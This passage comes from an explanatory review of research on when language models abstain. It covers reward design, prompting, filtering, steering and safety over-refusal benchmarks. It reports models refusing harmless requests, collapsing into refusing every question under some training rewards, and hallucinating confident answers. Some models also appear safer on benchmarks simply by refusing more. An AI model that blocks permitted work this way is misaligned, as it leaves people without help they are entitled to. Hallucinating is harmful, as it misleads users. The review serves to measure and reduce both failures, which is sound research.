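Qwen's abstention rate rose gradually, but Granite's jumped from 7% to 78% and then to 100%. Even with Qwen, correct answers fell as much as incorrect ones at the highest reward, by about 17 percentage points each. All the test questions had answers, and there were only about 100 of them, so figures near 50% could be off by 10 points.

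Jha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better calibrated internally, but a simpler explanation, the models' different accuracy, may account for much of the difference. Without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. If it couldn't tell which answers were right, its best policy would be to abstain on everything whenever the reward for abstaining was above −0.06. For Qwen, which got 67.5% right, that threshold would be 0.35. The models' behaviour roughly fits these thresholds, so both could be equally good at judging their own answers.

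The model's state before reinforcement learning can matter more than the reward. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite with R-Tuning's labels before reinforcement learning, it declined 4% to 8% of the medical questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. The same fine-tuning had the opposite effect on a set of open-ended maths problems. With a reward of −0.25, Granite declined 81% of the problems after R-Tuning and none without it.

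Granite declined none of the maths problems after reinforcement learning because it had answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them before training, which left practically no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it on examples with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions, followed by reinforcement learning. That version answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 39%. They point out that this halved the original model's errors (about 50%) while reducing correct answers by some 10 to 15 percentage points. But reinforcement learning without the random labels had reached 66% correct and 34% incorrect, so the version that abstains had 31 points fewer correct answers and only 8 points fewer errors.

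### Why answer rates collapse

Granite's jump is an extreme case of a common problem. Zhang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies which found that models trained to abstain end up in a narrow, cautious range of answer rates even when the rewards differ. The arithmetic of GRPO, the usual training method, partly explains this.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages it. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of *G* responses contains *k* abstentions, and all the others are errors. The advantage of each abstention is then

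√((*G* − *k*) / *k*)

The reward for abstaining does not appear in the formula because raising it increases both an abstention's margin over the group mean and the standard deviation, and the two effects cancel out. With two abstentions and six errors, the advantage of an abstention is 1.73 whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.9, as long as the reward for an error is lower. The same cancellation occurs in groups with only abstentions and correct answers, except that training then discourages abstaining. The exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups with all three outcomes.

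This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that coverage dropped abruptly as soon as an abstention earned slightly more than an error, and that further increases had little consistent effect. It also fits Granite's switch to mostly abstaining, which happened when an abstention earned somewhere between −0.25 and 0. Granite was right a little under half the time, and in a group with three correct answers, four errors and one abstention, training encourages the abstention if it earns more than −1/7.

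When models drift during training, they usually drift towards caution, because early on many groups contain no correct answer. Gao and colleagues found that most of the groups from which a model can learn when to abstain contained only errors and abstentions. Training on such groups always encourages abstention. Once a model abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. They call this the "abstention trap". With TruthRL's reward and a batch size of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention.

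Two proposed remedies, UCPO and TIAR, replace the fixed advantage for abstaining with one that changes during training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this can fully work, because Che and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the weakening of both the reward signal and the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version. Zhang and colleagues' method, TAPS, avoids the problem by leaving abstention to a separate filter.

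### KARL's changing reward

Gao and colleagues train the model itself to abstain, but the reward for abstaining depends on whether the model seems able to answer. If at least one response in a group is correct, correct answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. Whether abstaining is rewarded on a given question can therefore change as the model learns, which addresses the problem Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict.

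Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain accuracy reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model does not stop abstaining altogether. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

The table shows the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions. The training data came from Natural Questions.

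| | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, BioASQ | Qwen, Natural Questions | Qwen, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% | 43.2 / 35.0 / 21.8% |
| Accuracy reward only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0% | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0% | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8% |
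| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2% |

KARL produced many fewer wrong answers than the untrained models and about as many correct ones, or slightly more, which is a better result than TruthRL's or R-Tuning's. But the untrained model is an easy baseline to match, since training for accuracy alone gave 10 to 14 points more correct answers than KARL on Natural Questions. Some of the extra correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

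KARL also gives more wrong answers than TruthRL, so the choice between them depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On Natural Questions, KARL scores better only at error penalties below 1.5 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. On BioASQ, the limits are 3.4 for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. In Gao and colleagues' results, KARL has the highest score on Rely, their chosen composite, for every model and test except Qwen on ARC-Challenge, where TruthRL scores 91.1 and KARL 89.4. This exception contradicts their statement that KARL scores highest in every case.

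KARL's less cautious behaviour probably comes from counting a question as answerable whenever at least one answer in a group is correct. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight contains a correct one 57% of the time. KARL then penalises an abstention as heavily as an error, which is a poor way to train a model that gives medical advice.

The balance of rewards in the first stage also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only KARL's reward from the start, Llama's correct answers on Natural Questions fell to 36.0%. With only the accuracy reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and did not resume, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

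### Training on unanswerable questions

The studies discussed so far don't show what happens on questions with no answer. Liang and colleagues trained and tested Abstain-R1 on both answerable and unanswerable questions. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning with roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions.

On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, a definite answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. A response in the required format scores an extra point on either kind of question.

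The penalty for over-refusal makes the model more willing to answer. Suppose it gets 60% of answerable questions right and explains 80% of unanswerable ones correctly, so that abstaining on an unanswerable question earns 0.86 on average. If *q* is the probability that a question is unanswerable, abstaining earns 0.86*q* − (1 − *q*) and answering earns 0.6(1 − *q*). Abstaining is better only when *q* is above 65%, compared with 41% without the penalty.

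Liang and colleagues' results show the same effect. The wrong-answer and hallucination rates in this table are calculated from their other figures and may include some unusable responses.

| | Correct | Wrong | Over-refusal | Abstention | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
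| Abstain-R1 without the over-refusal penalty | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 95.6% |

Abstain-R1 improved abstention by 59 points and correct answering by 8, while over-refusal rose by less than 2. Removing the penalty raised abstention further but nearly doubled over-refusal. Replacing reinforcement learning with more supervised fine-tuning on the same questions also made the model too cautious. Abstention reached 78.4%, but the model answered only 47.1% of answerable questions correctly.

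Part of the gain in abstention may come from learning to put "I don't know" in the required box, and the test also drew on the same sources as the fine-tuning data. On Abstain-QA, which the team kept out of training, abstention rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%, while correct answering barely changed (52.9% to 53.3%) and over-refusal rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, another unseen benchmark, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the team tested only on its unanswerable questions.

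Abstain-R1 scored 10 points lower on correct answers than the version trained without unanswerable questions. It still scores higher overall if the penalty for errors is large enough, and the penalty required depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. The penalty must be above 0.14 if half the questions are unanswerable, and above 0.8 if only 5% are.

### Training for accuracy or reasoning

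In the last row of that table, training for accuracy raised the model's correct answers by 19 points but nearly eliminated abstention, even on questions with no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) called this the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues describe that work as showing that models trained this way invent missing conditions and answer confidently when a question leaves out necessary information.

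Liang and colleagues' result is in the same direction, but their test is weak because their starting model abstained on only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions. Gao and colleagues' accuracy-only training had a larger effect on Qwen, reducing the share of Natural Questions it declined from 32.5% to zero, although all of those questions have answers.

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) compares two larger reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on questions they should have declined. They also abstained less on such questions in maths and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. For s1.1, accuracy on answerable reasoning problems rose while abstention fell. The paper reports recall, precision and F1 for abstention but no over-refusal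 rate. F1 also fell, so any gain in precision did not make up for the lower recall.

The team also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses improved abstention in most scenarios, but supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for clear-cut correctness trains them to give definite answers even when they shouldn't.

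Longer reasoning did not help abstention much either. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of altered maths problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and two pairs are too few to show that reasoning training always has this effect.

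A model that stops abstaining may still have the information it would need to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training often weakened a model's own confidence signals, such as the probabilities it gave to its answers. But a probe retrained on the new model's activations could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Since Abstain-R1 also used reinforcement learning, the loss of abstention seems to depend on the reward and the training questions and isn't inevitable with reinforcement learning.

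### Removing the instruction to abstain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for an error. They trained two small models on trivia and maths, with a quarter of the maths problems unanswerable. These are the results for Qwen3-4B when the reward ignored its reasoning:

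| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable maths problems | 5.5% | 78.1% |
| Abstention on SelfAware's unanswerable questions | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| TriviaQA, correct / wrong | 33.7 / 65.9% | 41.2 / 18.8% |
| SimpleQA, correct / wrong | 2.7 / 70.6% | 0.7 / 5.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths), correct | 62.5% | 55.0% |

Qwen abstained far more and gave far fewer wrong answers, but it also lost most of its few correct answers on SimpleQA and became worse at competition maths. The other model, MiMo-7B, improved on AIME 2024 from 49.2% to 66.6%. Wang and colleagues blame Qwen's decline on the quality of their training data. They also found that the models learned to decline before they learned to answer better. MiMo's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, and most of the gain in correct answers came later. Stopping training early could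 therefore produce a model that declines more often but does not yet answer better.

The team then tested whether a model would still abstain without being told to. They trained it with an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the prompts. When they removed the instruction from every prompt at test time, the model's score on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

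Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to abstain in response to the instruction, not as a general skill. They don't explain why the uninstructed half of the training prompts made no difference. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for abstaining without an instruction if it never does so, a difficulty Jha and colleagues met on maths problems. The experiment is a single short report, so other models may not respond as strongly. It also gives no figures for over-refusal or for the same model with the instruction restored.

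Even so, a tester who always includes an instruction to abstain could badly overestimate how often a model will abstain in ordinary use. This applies to several of the results above. Jha and colleagues' prompts told the models to answer only if certain, and Gao and colleagues' prompt for the untrained baseline also allowed it to abstain.

A tester should therefore run the original and the trained model with and without the instruction, on both should-answer and should-abstain questions. If the original model does as well as the trained one when both have the instruction, the training added little. If the trained model abstains only with the instruction, developers can follow Wang and colleagues' advice and put it in the system prompt, the text that a product adds to every conversation. The tester should then use that exact prompt and a reworded version, in case the model has learned to respond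 only to that wording.

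## What prompting, filtering and steering do without retraining

Developers can also change when a model abstains without retraining it. They can add an instruction or documents to its input, filter its answers, intervene while it writes, or alter its internal activations. These methods usually take fewer resources than training and are easy to switch off, but like training, they can make the model answer fewer questions correctly.

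### Instructions and output filters

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient, an output filter, and the two together. The supplied text contained the answer to ten of the 50 questions in its mixed set. For the other 40, the correct response was to abstain, for example because two sources conflicted or the text was on the right subject but lacked the answer.

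The filter works without access to the model's internals:

1. The model answers three times, and the filter records the share of answers that agree (*A*).
2. The model answers a reworded question, and the filter measures how similar the new answer is (*P*).
3. The filter calculates what share of the answer's content words appear in the supplied text (*C*).
4. It withholds the answer if 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 is above 0.55.

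These counts are calculated from the published percentages:

| | Nothing added | Instruction | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, correct answers (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, hallucinations (of 40) | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, correct answers (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, hallucinations (of 40) | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, correct answers (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
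| GPT-3.5-turbo, hallucinations (of 40) | 25 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

The results give little support to the paper's recommendation to combine the two. For both GPT-4o models, the combination did no better or worse than the instruction alone, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it prevented one more hallucination. The 10% over-refusal rate in the GPT-4o models is one question out of ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

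The filter mostly failed on conflicting sources, where it let through seven of ten hallucinations from each GPT-4o model. The model had picked one source and kept repeating that source's answer in words from the text, so all three signals looked good. The two-answer consistency filter that Kalai and colleagues tested has a similar weakness, because it lets through a mistake that the model makes twice.

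Instructions can have very different effects on different models and tests. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told two small open models, LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (2 billion), to reply "unanswerable" if the image or text did not support an answer, and never to guess.

| Test | Correct answers to should-answer questions | Abstention on should-abstain questions |
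|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, questions about images (UNK-VQA) | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
| Qwen, the same image questions | 43.4% → 43.0% | 12.6% → 16.4% |
| Qwen, maths (average of three sets) | 71.3% → 67.5% | 71.0% → 82.4% |
| Qwen, questions that combine several documents (MuSiQue) | 48.3% → 36.0% | 83.3% → 90.9% |

The instruction made LLaVA nearly useless on the image questions but hardly affected Qwen. Developers therefore need to test an instruction with the model and the kind of question they plan to use. These figures don't show how many of the lost correct answers became over-refusals and how many became wrong answers.

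### Retrieved documents

Many products search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. This can help a great deal when the documents contain the answer. According to Huang, adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its strict accuracy by 47 points on a benchmark that includes changing facts and false premises. But a search can also return documents on the right subject that lack the answer. These might lead the model to guess or make it more cautious.

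*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Dataset | Text supplied with should-abstain questions | Over-refusal | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | None, and nobody knows the answer | 24% | 33% |
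| SQuAD 2.0 | A passage that seems relevant but lacks the answer | 22% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | Several documents, with a necessary one removed | 42% | 10% |

The effect of insufficient text varied. The models hallucinated most often with a single misleading passage and least often with an incomplete set of documents. On MuSiQue, however, they also declined 42% of the questions whose documents did contain the answer. The datasets differ in subject and difficulty, so the documents may not have caused these differences. MuSiQue questions take several steps of reasoning, and a model might decline because it can't complete all the steps.

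The small composite study also tested questions with insufficient documents. With nothing added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on three of the ten questions whose text was related but lacked the answer, and on all ten with conflicting sources. The instruction reduced both counts to zero. But caution about documents can also make a model refuse answerable questions, as GPT-4o often did on RefusalBench.

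A tester could isolate the effect of retrieval by asking each question three times: without documents, with documents that contain the answer, and with related documents that don't. The tester also has to decide whether the model may answer from memory. A correct answer that appears in none of the documents is a success if the model may, but a failure if users are told that answers come only from the documents.

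### Intervening while the model writes

Other methods change how the model chooses each word. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier layer, and favours words that are more probable in the last layer. Huang reports DoLa's results on TruthfulQA for LLaMA-33B, an early open model. The last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

| Response | Before | With DoLa |
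|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| Untrue | 37.5% | 43.6% |

TruthfulQA counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, so the middle row includes abstentions. DoLa made the model answer much more often, which added 17 points of useful answers and 6 points of false ones. That is an improvement only if the penalty for an error is below about 2.9. The first row alone does not show the increase in false answers.

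With reasoning models, developers can also intervene before the final answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models maths problems that researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable problems and limited each response to 10,000 tokens.

Some responses were abstentions, some were hallucinations, and others never reached a conclusion, which Liu and colleagues call *cognitive fixation*. In one example, a problem requires a calculation with an undefined operation, ⊗. The model notes that information may be missing, then discusses what ⊗ might mean, and repeats this until it runs out of tokens.

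Because of this third outcome, a tester can no longer calculate the hallucination rate by subtracting the abstention rate from 100%. These responses are not abstentions, since the model ran out of space, or hallucinations, since no user received a false answer. They belong with the empty and cut-off responses that the grading procedure labels "broken".

Liu and colleagues found signs that the models had often recognised that a problem was unanswerable. When they interrupted fixated responses at the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer, the models abstained at least once in more than half of the cases. Some of these abstentions could be luck, since a long response offers many points to interrupt. A probe of the models' activations gives stronger evidence, because by the end of the reasoning it usually identified unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

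The method monitors these activations as the model reasons. When they suggest that a problem is unanswerable, the method adds guidance towards abstaining and ends the reasoning early.

| Model | Correct answers to should-answer problems | Abstention on should-abstain problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.0% → 60.9% | 16.9% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.7% → 67.3% | 21.1% → 73.9% |
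| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.4% → 68.0% | 37.0% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% → 61.6% | 47.2% → 75.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.6% → 65.0% | 54.2% → 78.2% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while correct answering fell by at most 2.5. The new abstentions also seem well founded, since R1-Distill-Llama gave the right reason for 87% of its abstentions with the method, up from 85%. Stopping early is not enough by itself. Dynasor-CoT, an existing method that stops once the model's intermediate answers agree, raised the same model's abstention to only 35.9% and cut its correct answers to 55.3%.

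The small losses are less certain than the large gains. The percentages are consistent with a test of 284 problems of each kind, so the 1-point loss for R1-Distill-Llama would be three problems, and the true loss could be several times larger. The results also don't separate over-refusals from wrong answers, and they cover only maths.

### Steering every question

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. At each layer, the activations for a given position in the text can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave the model questions to answer from accompanying passages and looked for a direction in this space that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

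They began by running the model on examples of both kinds. At each layer and at several positions just after the prompt, they subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

**v** = mean(**h** for unanswerable questions) − mean(**h** for answerable questions)

This gave one candidate vector for each layer and position. They added each candidate to the activations for a separate set of questions, and kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to begin its reply with "unanswerable". Then they scaled the chosen vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength *α* and added the result to the activations. The table gives averages over four datasets and two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

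| Strength (*α*) | Over-refusal | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.0% | 19.4% |
| +2 | 95.2% | 96.8% |

The vector clearly controls whether the model abstains. But at full strength, the model declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones, so it was hardly better than a program that always declines. At the opposite extreme, the model answered nearly everything.

A short calculation shows why. The projection of the activations **h** onto the unit vector **v̂** measures how "unanswerable" a question looks to the model along this direction. After steering, the projection is

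(**h** + *α***v̂**) · **v̂** = **h** · **v̂** + *α*

Adding the same steering vector for every question raises all their scores along that direction by the same amount, so the order of the questions stays the same. Similarly, adding 20 marks to every exam paper changes how many candidates pass but not their ranking. Later layers can treat the questions differently, but the vector adds no new information about which ones have an answer.

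How Lavi and colleagues chose the vector may also have contributed. They picked the candidate that raised abstention most on average over the whole validation set, which contained both kinds of question, so this did not penalise over-refusal.

The same direction works much better as a detector. With the activations left unchanged, their projection onto the direction classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with an average F1 score (over both classes) of 84% for Llama and 82% for Gemma. On datasets the direction did not come from, recall on unanswerable questions fell by 7.4 points on average, compared with 30.2 for a trained classifier. The detector was weaker on questions with false premises, where its F1 was only 59% to 62% even with an adjusted threshold. A developer could use the projection as a confidence filter that withholds answers only when the score is high.

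### Steering only some questions

Hasanov and colleagues combine detection and steering in their method, Dr. No. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They collected questions that the unmodified model had correctly answered or correctly declined, then picked the three features most strongly associated with abstaining and the three most strongly associated with answering.

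During use, Dr. No adds the directions of the first three features and subtracts those of the other three. A *gate* between 0 and 1 scales the change for each question:

*g* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*u* − *τ*)/*T*))

Here *u* is the average activity of the abstention features at the end of the prompt. The threshold *τ* is halfway between the average *u* for unanswerable examples and the average for answerable ones, and *T* is a quarter of the gap between them. A question therefore gets 88% of the full push if its *u* equals the unanswerable average, and 12% if it equals the answerable average.

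The next table compares Dr. No with whichever confidence filter had the best combined score on each test.

| | Image questions, correct | Image questions, abstention | Maths, correct | Maths, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 37.5% | 33.2% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Best confidence filter | 30.4% | 48.5% | 68.9% | 84.9% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 69.2% | 88.2% |

Dr. No is slightly better than the filter in every column. But on the image questions, the 95% intervals for their combined scores overlap. Dense steering, which adds a vector without using a sparse autoencoder, came almost as close to Dr. No as the filter did, with 33.1% correct and 45.2% abstention.

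Results were less favourable on MM-UPD, which uses matched pairs of questions about images. A model gets credit only if it answers the solvable question and abstains on the unsolvable version.

| Why the second version is unsolvable | Unchanged | Instruction | Best filter | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
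| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 30.2% |

Hasanov and colleagues write that Dr. No improves on the instruction in all three subsets, but their figures show this only for the first. They suggest that its features mainly detect a mismatch between parts of the question. When only the correct option is missing, the image and question still fit together, so the features have less to detect.

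Even with the gate, raising the steering strength from 1 to 7 on the image questions increased abstention from 38.1% to 54.4% and reduced correct answers from 35.7% to 29.5%. Adding the abstention instruction made the model far too cautious, and it answered only 4.0% of image questions and 50.7% of maths questions correctly. The published component tests don't include the same steering without the gate, so it is unclear how much the gate protects correct answers.

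### Amplifying parts of the model

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They define a margin as the score of the most likely first word of an answer minus the score of the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unfortunately". A positive margin predicts an answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time.

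To find which components affect the margin, the study attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component. It tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open all the gates or close them all. The study calls the components whose gates resisted this pressure the *commit-abstain circuit*. The circuit contained 2% to 12% of each model's components. Its components that promote answering generally sit in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining.

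They then amplified each group up to threefold:

| Average over ten models | Over-refusal | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answering components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Each change reduced either over-refusal or hallucination by about as much as it increased the other. Amplifying the answering components much more strongly nearly eliminated over-refusal, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold left hallucination at about 26% (calculated from the results for each model). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal is too weak to overcome the earlier push towards answering.

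Their labels make this conclusion less certain. A component counts as "abstaining" if it contributes more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. By their own example, such a component could push towards answering on both, so amplifying it would not necessarily make the model abstain.

Reading the circuit worked better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components and used it to decide whether the model should answer. Over-refusal fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. They don't report the new hallucination rate, but their accuracy and recall figures imply that it fell from about 30% to 25%. Unlike amplification, the classifier therefore reduced both over-refusal and hallucination on average.

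MuSiQue is a large exception to the average. On its test half, the same figures imply that over-refusal fell from 47% to 19% while hallucination rose from 12% to 26%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the newly answered questions the model gets right, which the study did not measure. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the change is worthwhile at error penalties below about 2 if all the new answers are correct, but only below about 0.5 if half of them are.

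## Refusals on safety grounds

Training, prompts, filters and steering all change how readily a model declines a question. They can also change its safety refusals, which are meant to prevent harm. A tester who doesn't count these refusals separately can misread the results.

Safety researchers use the word "over-refusal" differently. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues apply it when a model withholds a helpful response although a safe and plausible one is possible. One of their examples is a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Safety over-refusal* is a clearer name, because the model may refuse even though it knows the answer.

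Testers need to measure both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. As with abstention, one rate isn't enough, because a program that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first, and a program that refuses nothing would get a perfect score on the second.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023), an early test of over-refusal. They wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. They also made 200 harmful counterparts through small edits, such as changing the target to a person. These counterparts expose a model that complies with everything, but they are not a full test of safety.

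OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts, a harder set of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 25 models, refusal rates on toxic and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.878. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, a 2026 article from the research organisation TAIRC, takes this as a sign that many models came to look safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. It also warns that some toxic prompts may have slipped into the harmless set, and that the models have since changed.

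*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still used both tests, combining 962 OR-Bench prompts with 214 from XSTest and counting indirect refusals as well as direct ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal. It compared defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With two existing defences, the refusal rate averaged under 1% on ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but on XSTest's harmless prompts it rose from 12% to about 21% with one and 28% with the other. Trivia questions seldom sound dangerous either, so a tester who measures over-refusal only on TriviaQA could miss a similar increase.

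The 2025 dataset FalseReject has a test set of about 1,100 harmless prompts. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) used 318 of them and graded each response as a refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance. Steering Qwen2.5 7B towards refusal cut its compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also cut full compliance with the harmless prompts by 18 points, from 56.3% to 38.4%. If partial compliance also counts as a success, the drop was only 7 points, from 95.3% to 88.4%, so the rule for scoring partial answers matters as much here as it does for factual questions.

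*Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts* (2026) describes a benchmark also called RefusalBench but unrelated to the one discussed earlier. It tests 19 models on 141 prompts, plus 15 separate ones that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

Anthropic publishes both rates in the system cards for its Claude models. The tests change between cards, so each pair of models below comes from a single comparison. The first pair is from the *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025), and the second is from *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

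| | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The difference in refusals between Opus 4 and 4.1 is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview refused far fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6 but gave harmful responses more often. A single average over all topics would not show that almost all of that increase came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6.

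Over-refusal can be concentrated in a few topics. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and the refused requests were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

When rates are this close to zero, a test can hardly distinguish one model from another. Anthropic's system card of February 2026 also includes a harder set of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But it still found a trade-off on coding tests related to cybersecurity, where Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

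### Recording why the model declined

The February card covers refusals of harmless requests in one chapter, and factual questions and false premises in another. Hallucination tests often don't separate them this way. When Itai and colleagues applied AbstentionBench's judging prompt to harmful requests, the judge counted the model's safety refusals as abstentions.

Suppose a vet asks what dose of Zorvaline, a drug that does not exist, would kill a dog. A model that replies "I can't help with harming animals" avoids giving a false answer without recognising that the drug is invented. If the vet asks for the usual dose instead, the model may make one up.

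Suppose a tester has 200 questions the model should answer and 200 it should abstain from, and 50 in each group sound dangerous. The developers add an instruction to be careful, and its only effect is to make the model refuse more of the dangerous-sounding questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **200 should-abstain questions** | | |
| Declined because knowledge or information was lacking | 80 | 80 |
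| Declined on safety grounds | 5 | 35 |
| Answered (hallucination) | 115 | 85 |
| **200 should-answer questions** | | |
| Declined because knowledge or information was lacking | 10 | 10 |
| Declined on safety grounds | 2 | 32 |
| Answered | 188 | 158 |

If the tester counts refusals together regardless of reason, abstention rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, so the instruction seems to have made the model better at recognising what it can't answer. When the tester counts each reason separately, abstention stays at 40%. The model gives 30 fewer false answers, but a tester wouldn't see that improvement on questions that don't sound dangerous.

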